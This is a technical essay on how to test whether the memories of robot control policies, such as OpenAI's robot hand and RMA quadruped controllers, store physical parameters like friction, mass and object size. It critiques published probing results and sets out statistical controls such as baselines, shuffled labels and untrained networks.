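A majority-class baseline always gives the most common label, without using the memory. Akkaya and colleagues reported 50–60% accuracy for predicting whether a cube was heavier than a stated average, and more than 80% for cube size. Always answering "heavier" would score about 65% for the block and 56% for the Rubik's cube, so the scores for mass are no evidence that either policy's memory contained it. For the size of the Rubik's cube, the baseline is about 53%, so a score above 80% is evidence that the memory contained size.

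They also found that probes predicted mass better from the block policy's memory than from the Rubik's cube policy's, and suggested that mass matters more to a policy that tosses the block around. But the baseline is also higher for the block policy, so the unbalanced labels alone could have produced the gap.

R² already compares the probe with a baseline that ignores the memory and always predicts the mean label. An information estimate makes a similar comparison, as long as the label entropy H(θ) is computed from the actual frequencies of the labels and not from the number of bins.

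### Environments that drop out

The bias that arises when hard environments end episodes early is called survivorship. An example shows how large it can be.

Suppose half the cubes are rough and half are slippery. The hand takes 4 seconds to flip a rough cube and drops it on 1% of flips. It takes 7 seconds to flip a slippery cube and drops it on 10% of flips. Even if the hand never adapts, the average flip time falls from 5.5 seconds on the first flip to 4.4 seconds after 20 flips, because 82% of the rough cubes are still in play but only 12% of the slippery ones. A probe for friction would seem to improve too, even if the memory is empty, because always answering "rough" is right 50% of the time at the start and 87% after 20 flips.

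Akkaya and colleagues timed only trials that reached 50 flips, so survivorship can't explain why the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. They couldn't filter failure rates this way, because a trial that reaches 50 flips has not failed. In the example above, the failure rate falls from 5.5% to 2.2% per flip without any learning, so the decline they observed in early failures is weaker evidence of adaptation than the faster flips.

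If a probing study keeps only the environments that last until the final recording, its results describe only the easier ones, but keeping them all shifts the chance level. In the example, the uncertainty about friction falls from 1 bit to 0.56 bits as slippery cubes drop out, so even a perfect memory could then add at most 0.56 bits.

Survivorship causes a further problem when one probe covers all time steps, because the step number then predicts the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so they can learn only which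 positions tend to succeed. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The equivalent control for an adaptive policy is to shuffle the friction labels among the episodes still running at a given step.

### What the policy can see at the moment

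An LSTM's hidden state depends on its current input, so a probe on the memory partly reads the current observation. To measure how much the observation provides, the researcher trains a probe on it alone. Suppose this probe's cross-entropy in the friction example is 2.6 bits, so the observation provides 0.4 of the original 3 bits. If a probe on the observation and the memory together reaches 2.0 bits, the memory adds 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 bits.

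The probe on the observation should be at least as powerful as the probe on the memory, and tuned as carefully. Otherwise, the memory can appear to add information that the observation already contains. For example, when two fingertips grip a cube, the distance between them gives the cube's width. A linear probe may fail to compute that distance from the fingertips' coordinates, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the width was available only in the memory.

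Akkaya and colleagues do not report an observation-only probe. Their probe's accuracy was near chance at step 1, so the starting observation revealed little. But after several seconds the fingers have usually closed on the cube, and their positions may be a good indication of its size.

When the observations are images, a vision network that never trained on the task is a good comparison. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, trained models to predict the outcomes of a robot's actions. They used linear probes to test whether the models' internal representations, or latents, contained the positions of the robot and the objects. They also trained the same kind of probe on features from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photos. The table gives the typical errors for a task with one arm (Square) and a task with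 two (Transport).

| Task and target | Task-trained latent | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Square, object position | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Square, gripper position | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Square, gripper orientation | 10.5° | 10.4° |
| Transport, payload position | 84 mm | 88 mm |
| Transport, gripper positions (two arms) | 87 / 57 mm | 77 / 61 mm |
| Transport, gripper orientations (two arms) | 5.8° / 4.0° | 6.4° / 5.3° |

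The task-trained latent was better on four of the eight measurements, worse on three and equal on one. An and colleagues correctly conclude that their latent retains physical information. But the comparison gives no reason to think that training on the task put the information there, since a network trained on photographs has about as much. Without the ImageNet column, an error of 30 mm could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to track the object.

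A random projection is a version of this control that takes less compute. It multiplies the features by a matrix of random numbers to reduce them to the size of the memory being tested, so that both probes have the same number of inputs. Yao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one in *UniLAP* to test whether their robot policy's latent predicts the actions recorded in robot data. They projected features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and called the resulting probe score the appearance floor. The latent had an R² of 0.115 against a floor of 0.024 on the Bridge dataset, and 0.194 against a floor of 0.104 on the Fractal dataset.

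Yao and colleagues describe their latent as far above the floor, but on Fractal the floor is more than half of the latent's score. Although the latent scores much higher on Fractal than on Bridge, its margin over the floor is about 0.09 on both, so most of the difference comes from how much can be predicted from the images alone. The floor may also be too low, because a random projection discards much of the information in the original features.

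### Movement that gives the parameter away

A policy moves differently in different environments, so a probe may read the present movement instead of a stored estimate. For example, a wide cube forces a hand's fingers apart even if the policy does not adapt, so a probe could predict the cube's width from the finger positions. An observation-only probe detects some of these cases but misses differences that extend over several steps, such as how quickly a box responds to a push. A memory that tracks the last half second of motion would let a probe predict friction, but the information would disappear as soon as the hand let go.

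The researcher can test for this by matching the physical state across environments:

1. Run the policy for 60 steps in simulated environments with different friction values.
2. Set all the simulators to the same positions and velocities, and leave each memory as it is.
3. For the next ten steps, replace the policy's actions with a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on friction, such as holding the hand still above the box.
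4. Train a new probe on the resulting memory states and test it in environments that the probe has not seen.

During the ten steps, every memory receives the same inputs apart from sensor noise. If the probe can still predict friction, the information must have been in the memory before the physical states were matched, and it lasted without being refreshed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the memory may never have held a lasting estimate, or the sudden jump may have disrupted it, since training included no such jumps. Letting the policy resume control and checking whether it still performs well helps distinguish these explanations.

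Another test is to change the parameter during the episode. Akkaya and colleagues redrew all the randomized parameters partway through a trial while keeping the LSTM's hidden state and the positions of the hand and cube. A researcher could do the same with friction alone and probe the memory at every step afterwards. A probe that reads a stored estimate should keep predicting the old value for a while before moving to the new one, whereas a probe that reads the movement would change as soon as the movement does. This works for friction or mass but not for cube size, since changing the size would suddenly leave the fingers inside the cube or no longer touching it.

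On a real robot, where neither test is practical, the researcher can search the recordings for pairs of moments that come from different environments but have nearly the same physical state and recent motion. The probe then has to identify which environment had the higher friction, and guessing would be right half the time.

### Information already in the history

Even if the information comes from past experience, the policy may not have estimated the friction itself. Its memory may contain a partial record of the observations, from which the probe computes the friction. Two controls, probing the raw history and probing an untrained network, help to distinguish these cases.

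A linear probe on the raw history shows how well the parameter can be predicted with almost no processing. A more powerful decoder, such as a recurrent network trained to predict the parameter directly, estimates how much information the history contains. Predictions from an effective memory should be clearly better than those of the linear probe on the raw history and may be nearly as good as the recurrent network's.

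*What Can Latent World Models Know?* uses a recurrent decoder to check whether the stiffness of simulated objects in PokeWorld can be predicted from the inputs. From 16 steps of images, finger movement and touch readings, the decoder predicted stiffness with an R² of 0.78. A linear probe reached 0.50 on a world model trained on the same inputs to predict future touch readings, and about zero on one trained to predict only its own representation of future steps. Without the decoder, a reader might have concluded from the last result that the touch readings contained no information about stiffness.

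Probing an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights shows whether training made a difference. The researcher has to feed it the trajectories recorded from the trained policy. If the untrained network chose its own actions, it would act almost at random and collect different evidence, so a difference in probe results could come from the evidence rather than the memory. Studies of maps in the memories of navigation agents also use untrained networks as a baseline.

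Random networks can do surprisingly well, because they often pass their inputs on in a form that a probe can read. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, a model trained on recordings of real robots encoded the current contact force with an R² of 0.88, which looks impressive until one sees that the same network scored 0.91 before training. Force was one of its inputs. Predicting the force 0.4 seconds ahead gave a more useful comparison:

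| Method of predicting future force | R² |
|---|---|
| Assume the force stays the same | 0.31 |
| Probe on the untrained network | 0.38 |
| Probe on the trained network | 0.47 |
| Recurrent decoder on the raw sensor history | 0.46 |

Training therefore added about 0.09, and the resulting representation was as good as a decoder built for the purpose.

An untrained LSTM can be too weak a baseline for a probe. With small random weights, its forget gates sit near 0.5, so the cell state loses about half its content at every step and reflects only the last few observations. If the evidence about friction came from a box slipping 50 steps ago, a probe that does better on the trained network than on the untrained one shows only that the trained network remembers for longer. A stricter baseline is a network trained on the same task with friction held constant, because it has learned to remember but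 did not need to estimate friction.

In the friction example, suppose a recurrent decoder on the full history recovers 1.2 bits and a probe on the untrained LSTM recovers 0.5. The 0.9 bits recovered from the trained memory are then 0.4 more than the untrained LSTM gives, and about three quarters of what the decoder recovers.

### Probes that memorize

A powerful probe can memorize its training data, but this doesn't help it in new environments. Shuffling the labels checks that the test environments are new. The researcher reassigns friction values at random among the environments, gives every state in an episode the same shuffled label, and trains the probe as before. The probe should then score at chance on the test data. If it scores higher, states from the same episode have probably ended up in both the training and the test data. Shuffling the labels of individual states would miss this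 error, because neighbouring states would no longer share a label for the probe to remember.

Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much scores vary by luck. For eight equally likely bins and 400 test environments, chance accuracy is 12.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the best of 24 would score about 16% on average with shuffled labels. Each shuffled run should therefore repeat every choice made in the real one, including the choice of layer.

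Shuffled labels sometimes only set a scale. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. Every model shares the same control, which takes the true simulator state as input rather than any model's latent. The control makes scores comparable between models, but it can't show whether a probe on a particular latent is exploiting something incidental.

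Other kinds of memorization survive a proper split, because some features appear in both the training and the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this in probes that identify a word's part of speech from a language model's representations. Words such as "the" occur in both sets, so a probe could simply learn a label for each word. They built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random label and using that label wherever the word appeared. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They define

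selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but could memorize almost any labelling of the words. Reducing the number of hidden units made it more selective, while dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

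Selectivity can also change how a trained network compares with an untrained one. On the same task, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network and 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing words. Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained models clearly beat untrained ones when the probes had less training data.

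For an adaptive policy, the equivalent of a word is any feature that recurs across episodes. If a hand moves boxes to one of 20 targets, the researcher can assign a random friction bin to each target and train a probe on those labels. A high score means the probe can identify the target and memorize its label, so it could use any chance association between targets and friction in the recordings. Assigning a random label to each environment would not work as a control task, because no probe could predict the labels of new environments.

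Pimentel and colleagues criticize selectivity, arguing that the control task is unlike the real one because the best strategy is pure memorization and a word such as "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Selectivity also seems to fail in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that a high control score may not be due to the probe alone, because the representation may also make random labels easy to learn.

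*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe or to learn it from the data. A probe that has to memorize needs a long description even if it ends up accurate. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not require careful tuning of probe size. It suits small studies of policies, since a probe needs fewer environments to start predicting friction well when the memory makes friction easy to read.

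Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. For a study of an adaptive policy, the controls are:

| Control | What it rules out | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Unbalanced labels explain the accuracy | 60% accuracy when 65% of environments share one label |
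| Same environments at every time step | Hard environments dropped out | The rise in accuracy or speed disappears when only full-length episodes count |
| Current observation only | The parameter is visible at that moment | Adding the memory to the observation does not lower the cross-entropy |
| Generic image features or a random projection | Any reasonable encoding of the images would do | ImageNet features locate the object to within 30 mm, and so does the trained latent |
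| Matched physical state | The probe reads the present movement | Accuracy falls to chance once all environments look and move alike |
| Raw history | The observations give the parameter away without any processing | A linear probe on the recorded observations does as well as one on the memory |
| Untrained network, same trajectories | The architecture preserves the information without learning | Random weights score 0.91 and trained weights 0.88 |
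| Labels shuffled by environment | Data leaked between training and test sets, or the best of many results was luck | The probe beats chance on meaningless labels |
| Control task on a recurring feature | The probe looks up labels from incidental features | Accuracy on random labels is nearly as high as on the real ones |

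## Decoding friction, mass and object size from robot controllers

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a controller that turned a block in a robot hand. OpenAI's engineers gave the controller a memory, an LSTM, because they expected it to infer physical properties. Many of the randomized settings stayed constant for a whole episode, so the LSTM could use the first moments of contact to infer the block's weight or how fast the index finger could move, and adjust its behaviour. A year later, Akkaya and colleagues tested this idea by probing the memory of two policies, one that turned a block to a requested orientation and one that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

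### What the probes found in OpenAI's robot hand

Each policy passed its observations through a layer of 2,048 units into an LSTM with 1,024 units. The training method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated environment calibrated to the real hand and widens the range of each parameter as the policy improves. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, measures how well the policy does there, and moves the edge outwards if the policy does well or inwards if it does badly.

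Each parameter had its own probe, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The probe took the sum of the LSTM's hidden and cell states as input and predicted whether the parameter was above a stated average. As the hand handled the object, accuracy rose from near chance to more than 80% for size but stayed at 50–60% for mass.

The table gives the range and threshold for each parameter, along with the majority-class baseline under uniform sampling.

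| Parameter | Block: range (threshold) | Baseline | Rubik's cube: range (threshold) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 46–64 mm (55) | 50% | 49–66 mm (57) | 53% |
| Simulator time step | 0.05–0.15 s (0.10) | 50% | 0.05–0.13 s (0.09) | 50% |
| Gravity | 6–14 m/s² (9.8) | 53% | 6–14 m/s² (9.8) | 53% |
| Mass | 23–179 g (78) | 65% | 36–158 g (90) | 56% |

The result for mass does not clearly beat its baseline, and it is also puzzling. A probe trained to convergence should at least learn which label is more common, so it should score about 65% on the block's mass even at step 1, but Akkaya and colleagues report accuracy close to random guessing at that step. The masses may therefore have split more evenly than the stated range implies, in which case a score near 60% would be weak evidence that the memory contains some information about mass.

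Akkaya and colleagues reported that the 0.9-bit gain from their eight-bin probe came in under five seconds. They point out that this timing fits the hand's behaviour, since the first flip takes five to six seconds and later flips are faster.

Unlike that entropy-based figure, the accuracy scores give a lower bound on the information in memory. For one block policy, the two-way probe was right 83% of the time on evenly balanced labels. The remaining uncertainty about the label is then at most

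H(0.17) = −0.17 log₂ 0.17 − 0.83 log₂ 0.83 ≈ 0.66 bits,

so the memory contains at least 0.34 bits about size. If it holds the true size plus a bell-shaped error, 83% accuracy corresponds to about 0.7 bits. The reported 0.9 bits is therefore plausible, although the accuracy guarantees only about a third of a bit.

### Broader randomization or longer training

Akkaya and colleagues expected policies trained on more varied environments to store more information about the environment. They probed four block policies for block size at step 60, 4.8 seconds into the episode. They measured the breadth of randomization by averaging the natural logarithm of each parameter's range width over all parameters.

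| Policy | Training time | Breadth (nats per parameter) | Probe accuracy for size | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 68% ± 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 75% ± 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 79% ± 2.2 | 13.3 |
| XL | longer, with more compute | 0.305 | 83% ± 1.4 | 16.0 |

The gap between the Small and XL policies is about six standard errors, so the trend is very unlikely to be noise. But training time also increases with breadth. Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of a single training run, and XL comes from a much longer one. A policy with more training may use its memory better for any purpose. It may also handle the block more skilfully during those 4.8 seconds, and so gather more evidence about the block's size.

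The labels could also cause part of the trend. Between the Small and XL policies, the training ranges widened by an average factor of e^(0.305 + 0.881) ≈ 3.3. If the memory always held the block's size with a typical error of 3.8 mm, a probe would be right 83% of the time over an 18 mm range, but only about 64% of the time over a range 3.3 times narrower. If the researchers tested each policy on its own training range, accuracy could therefore have risen this much without any improvement in the memory. If they tested all four policies on the widest range, the less trained ones were tested on sizes absent from their training.

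Akkaya and colleagues had already trained policies that could be used to separate the effect of randomization breadth from that of training time. One used hand-chosen ranges with a breadth of about −0.348 and trained for 13.78 days on the same amount of compute as the Large policy. They also trained four policies from scratch with fixed ranges, all for the same length of time. Probing these policies for object size would have been a much better test of whether broader randomization leads to more informative memories.

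### Resetting the memory and breaking a joint

The behavioural tests used 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the Rubik's cube, up to 50 times. The researchers disturbed the system after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, and measured the time per flip and the chance of failure.

In one version, Akkaya and colleagues reset only the LSTM's memory. The next flip took much longer, and the policy then sped up again. The delay was smaller than at the start of a trial, and the failure rate stayed close to zero. They explain that the hand already had the cube in a convenient position, whereas trials begin with the cube placed at random. Part of the early speed-up in an ordinary trial therefore probably comes from settling the cube in the hand.

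The reset is good evidence that the memory contains something useful, but it doesn't show what. The policy receives noisy positions and orientations but no velocities, so the LSTM probably also tracks how the cube is moving, and a reset erases that too. Recovering a velocity should take a fraction of a second, while re-estimating the cube's physical properties should take several seconds of handling. So the number of flips the policy needs to recover is more informative than the size of the initial delay.

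In another version, the researchers redrew all the randomized physical parameters and kept the memory. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but the policy failed more often than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it acted on the old dynamics. If so, the failures would be strong evidence that the policy relies on stored estimates, but the change in physics could itself make the hand drop the cube. Redrawing the parameters and resetting the memory together would distinguish these explanations. If outdated estimates cause the failures, the policy should fail less often with an empty memory than with an outdated one.

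Disabling a random joint had a longer-lasting effect. When the joint was broken from the beginning, the policy kept getting faster and more reliable through all 50 flips, though it never did as well as with a healthy hand. When the joint broke partway through, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, but the policy never quite did as well as when the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that its memory may have become less adjustable, or that the gap may come from the policy having had at least ten more flips with the broken joint in the other case.

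None of these tests changed only the policy's estimate of cube size. They show that the policy adapts and depends on its memory, and the probes show that the memory contains information about cube size. Showing that the policy uses this estimate to adapt would require editing the estimate and checking whether the grip changes to match. Besides the observation-only probe, the study lacks probes on an untrained network and on a policy trained with only one cube size.

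In informal observations of the real robot, the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after being stuck on a difficult face rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues guess that, in the second case, the memory had lost information that matters for flips because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. Probing the memory throughout such a pause would show whether the probe's predictions of cube size become less accurate.

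### A two-legged robot

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained LSTM policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot built by Agility Robotics. They compared networks trained with randomized dynamics to otherwise identical networks trained without randomization, a control that the OpenAI study lacked. The randomization varied 61 parameters, including joint mass and damping and the position of the pelvis's centre of mass. For each policy they tested, they trained a decoder on 40,000 pairs of memory states and true parameters and tested it on 10,000 more.

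For most parameters, the decoder did equally well whether or not the policy was trained with randomization. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that any LSTM compresses the history well enough for a decoder to make approximate guesses. Without the comparison, those guesses could have been mistaken for evidence that the policies had learned to identify the robot's dynamics.

The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which they had randomized most aggressively. The decoder's average error was 41% lower for the networks trained with randomization (1.77 mm) than for the others (2.99 mm). They conclude that the policies could tolerate variation in joint mass and damping without estimating it, whereas no single way of walking worked for every position of the centre of mass.

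This explanation is reasonable, but the reported errors are hard to interpret. The stated range for the centre of mass is 31 cm wide, so always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 78 mm. Both kinds of network have errors of only a few millimetres, so by comparison they encode the position almost perfectly. Yet the reported percentage errors, 31% and 62%, seem too large for such small errors over that range, even though a few true values near zero can inflate a percentage. The range in the decoding data may have been narrower than the stated one. The paper also gives the number of data points but not the number of environments, so it is unclear whether states from one episode appeared in both the training and the test data.

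The two kinds of network may also have produced different trajectories. In a separate simulated test with ten random sets of dynamics, the LSTM policies trained without randomization fell over within two seconds, on average, in four of the ten sets. The randomized ones kept walking for the full 40 seconds in every set. If the decoding data came from similar runs, many of the memory states used to decode the unrandomized networks came from falling robots. Replaying the same recorded trajectories through both networks would have removed this difference.

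Siekmann and colleagues also projected the memory states onto the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed 28 clusters, which matched the 28 ticks of the clock signal for the walking cycle. Much of the variation in this memory therefore reflects the phase of the stride. Probes of walking robots need recordings from the same phases in every environment, because an uneven sample of phases could hide the parameter's effect or be mistaken for it.

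On the real robot, all ten LSTM policies trained with randomization walked for more than 40 seconds, compared with two of the ten trained without it. Memoryless policies trained with randomization shook so much that the researchers did not risk running them. Memory and randomization together clearly helped, but the decoder's results support only the narrower conclusion that one of the 61 randomized parameters is easier to decode after randomized training.

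### Memory used for other purposes

A recurrent controller may benefit from memory without estimating any environment parameter. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares an LSTM policy for a humanoid robot with a memoryless one. On the basic walking task, the two policies' energy use per unit distance differed by only 3–7%. When training also included an objective that encouraged natural motion, the memoryless policy got stuck in more than 85% of tests with random commands, compared with fewer than 20% for the LSTM. The paper attributes the LSTM's advantage to coordination over time, which doesn't require knowledge of friction or mass.

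An LSTM may also fail to use the older part of its history. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that adding the last four time steps as a direct input helped a convolutional network that reads a long fixed window, but did not help an LSTM, which also performed worse overall. The paper suggests that LSTM policies may quickly settle on a strategy that relies mainly on recent history. A researcher could check this by probing for a parameter that the robot can sense only early in the episode and measuring how long it remains decodable.

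Some tasks require little information about the object. *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021) reports success rates above 70% on a standard set of household objects for policies that had no explicit knowledge of the objects' shapes. A probe for shape might well fail on such a policy. To help interpret a failed probe, a researcher can train a second policy that receives the probed parameter as an input. If the second policy performs no better, storing the parameter would have done little to improve the original one.

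### Estimates trained from simulator data

In the policies above, any estimate in memory emerged from training on reward alone. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, instead trained a four-legged robot to estimate its environment from the true parameters, which a simulator can provide. Researchers call this privileged information because the robot can't access it in the real world. The method, rapid motor adaptation, has two stages:

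1. An encoder compresses 17 privileged numbers into a vector z of eight numbers, called the extrinsics. The 17 numbers are the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a policy that receives z.
2. The researchers freeze the policy and train an adaptation module to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of movement.

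On the real robot, the adaptation module's estimate ẑ replaces z. The module trains on trajectories in which the robot acts on the module's own estimates, including inaccurate early ones, so its training data include stumbles and recoveries.

The encoder received friction as an input, and supervised training taught the adaptation module to reproduce the encoder's output, z. Finding friction in the module's output, ẑ, therefore confirms that the training worked, but doesn't show that a policy will discover friction for itself. Comparing z with ẑ is more useful. If a probe can predict friction from z but not from ẑ, the encoder kept the information but the recent movements didn't reveal it. If the probe fails on both, the encoder probably discarded friction because the policy had little use for it.

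The training objective also limits what ẑ can express. The module minimizes the squared error E‖ẑ − z‖², and the best possible prediction is the average of z given the recent history:

ẑ = E[z | last 50 states and actions].

Like any single estimate, this average doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty, so the policy can't use it to decide when to test the ground before committing to a gait. The first stage of training also gave the policy no incentive to learn such tests, because z was always exact.

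The adaptation module stores only the last 50 steps, so after half a second of identical inputs, ẑ would be the same in every environment. An LSTM could in principle retain an estimate for much longer. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a 70-step window, about two seconds long.

Kumar and colleagues tracked the extrinsics as the robot, with plastic-covered feet, crossed an oily sheet. The robot succeeded in 90% of its runs over the oil. In the run they plotted, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip. The gait then returned roughly to its normal rhythm, with slightly higher torque at the knee, but the two numbers kept their new values. This suggests that the estimate follows the slipperiness of the surface and not just the disturbance to the gait. However, the plot shows only two selected numbers from one run, and the researchers did not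 fit a probe.

### Reading size and mass from a hand's extrinsics

*In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a robot hand that rotates objects with its fingertips. The hand has no vision or touch sensors, and its adaptation module uses only joint positions and past commands. The policy trained only on cylinders in simulation, and the real hand then rotated more than 30 objects of various shapes, weighing 5 to 200 grams.

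To see what the extrinsics represented, they replaced the object in the real hand every 30 seconds, using six objects in one continuous run. One of the eight extrinsics values was higher for objects with larger diameters, and another was higher for lighter objects. The module tracked these changes even though the object never changed within an episode during training.

With so few objects and eight numbers, some apparent matches could be luck. Across six objects, a number unrelated to mass has a 5.8% chance of a rank correlation with mass of at least 0.83 in either direction. If the eight numbers were independent, the chance that at least one would reach this level by luck is 1 − 0.942⁸ ≈ 0.38. The match is more credible than this suggests because the encoder received the true diameter and mass during training. Still, a regression tested on new objects would be stronger evidence than two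 curves selected from eight.

Qi and colleagues also froze the estimated extrinsics after the first time step, and the average rotation reward in simulation fell from 222 to 91. The policy therefore needs updates to the extrinsics, but not necessarily about size or mass. The privileged information also included the object's position, which changes constantly as the fingers move it, so much of the drop may have come from an outdated position. A better test would freeze only the parts of the estimate that track mass or diameter.

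Their other evidence is that the average torque rose almost linearly with the object's mass, which they interpret as the policy behaving differently with different weights. But the hand's low-level controller applies more torque whenever a load holds a joint away from its target, so the torque would rise somewhat even if the policy sent the same commands for every object. Comparing the policy's target positions for light and heavy objects would avoid this problem.

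### Physical parameters or a learned code

Both teams compared their learned code with explicit system identification, in which the module predicts the physical parameters themselves. They also tested a single robust policy that received no estimate and a version without adaptation.

| Method | Four-legged robot, success in simulation | Hand, rotation reward in simulation | Real hand, heavy objects, radians turned |
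|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters available | 76.2% | 233.7 | not possible |
| Learned code estimated from history | 73.5% | 222.3 | 24.0 |
| Physical parameters estimated from history | 56.5% | 174.4 | 10.4 |
| Robust policy, no estimate | 62.4% | 176.1 | 9.7 |
| No adaptation | 52.1% | 90.9 | failed |

The learned code did much better than explicit estimates in all three comparisons, and explicit estimates did not clearly improve on having none. Kumar and colleagues conclude that predicting the exact parameters is both difficult and unnecessary. Some parameters affect the robot's movement in the same way, so the history can't distinguish them, and the policy can take the right action without distinguishing them. A module that predicts all 17 environment parameters may also use most of its capacity on the 12 that are motor strengths, even if friction or payload matters much more for staying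 upright.

In the simulated test of the four-legged robot, the parameters also had a 1% chance of changing at each step within an episode. The robot acted 100 times a second, so the parameters changed once a second on average. This rewards tracking changes quickly more than accumulating evidence carefully. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an explicit estimate would work if friction and payload stayed fixed for a whole episode, as they did in the OpenAI experiments.

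The opposite result is possible when the task itself depends on the parameter. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell et al., 2025) adds an explicit parameter estimator to Dreamer, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model of its environment. In one task, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so it needs to know the mass itself. The system with the estimator scored 555, compared with 168 for plain Dreamer. The gap was much smaller, 766 against 716, when a simulated figure had to run on surfaces with varying friction, which only requires a gait that suits the ground.

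Byrd and colleagues also separated storing the parameter from using it. In one variant, they trained the model's memory to predict the hidden parameter but did not give the prediction to the policy directly. This variant averaged 442 across five tasks, compared with 473 for plain Dreamer. Giving the prediction to the policy as well raised the average to 473. The full system, in which a separate LSTM estimates the parameter and feeds the world model, averaged 669. A probe would probably have found the parameter in the first variant's memory, because the memory was trained to predict it, yet the policy did no better than plain Dreamer's.

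These comparisons suggest testing several targets when probing a policy trained only on reward. Even if friction and payload are hard to decode separately, a combination that determines the best action may be easy to decode. A researcher could train a second policy on the true parameters, as Kumar and colleagues did, and use its eight-number code as the target. If a probe predicted this code better than suitable controls do, that would suggest the first policy had extracted similar information from experience. Kumar and colleagues can't settle the question with their own controller, and when they trained a single policy directly on the history, it had unnatural gaits and performed poorly.

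### Newer controllers

Later robots still learn from privileged data but use different sensors and networks. *AnyRotate* (2024) describes a hand that rotates objects using touch and joint positions. A teacher policy receives the object's properties, and a student learns to reproduce the teacher's latent vector and actions from a sequence of past observations. The student reached goals less accurately than the teacher, so the researchers loosened the goal tolerance during its training. The shortfall may come from properties that touch does not reveal, or from the student's training. Probing both latent vectors for the same properties would help to distinguish these explanations.

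In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to convert the simulator's physical parameters into a vector that helps a transformer predict the robot's next state. A second encoder learns to infer this vector from a short window of states and actions. The vector encodes what changes the predicted motion, rather than what changes the best action as in rapid motor adaptation, so it may include properties that the policy doesn't need. A probe could therefore find the payload more easily in this vector than in the one from rapid motor adaptation, even if the policy makes no better use of that information.

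Dai and colleagues argue that purely history-based encoders struggle to reconstruct physical information under severe disturbances. Byrd and colleagues similarly cite earlier work for the view that a recurrent model captures hidden parameters poorly unless training targets them explicitly. These claims seem to conflict with OpenAI's result for cube size, but neither implies that a memory trained on reward contains no physical information. Size also affects nearly every grasp, and 83% accuracy on a two-way question is still a coarse estimate.

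A description of a recurrent controller is not evidence of what its memory stores. *Learning to infer and manipulate through distributed whole-arm interaction* (2026) presents a soft robot arm whose policy receives neither the object's position nor its contact state. The policy's recurrent network has two layers of 256 units and starts each episode with an empty state. Because a single observation is not enough to determine the situation, the memory is the natural place for an estimate of the object's position. The update equation shows only that the network could store such an estimate. Decoding the position from the network's state at successive moments of contact would show whether it does.

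There is less evidence about transformers and vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, than about LSTMs. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of such a model and could predict how much of the task remained, but this quantity changes at every step and may be partly visible in the images. Li and colleagues decoded a bar's centre of mass, but from a vector that their method adjusts to reduce prediction errors. Neither result shows whether a transformer trained only to act would accumulate evidence about friction in its context.

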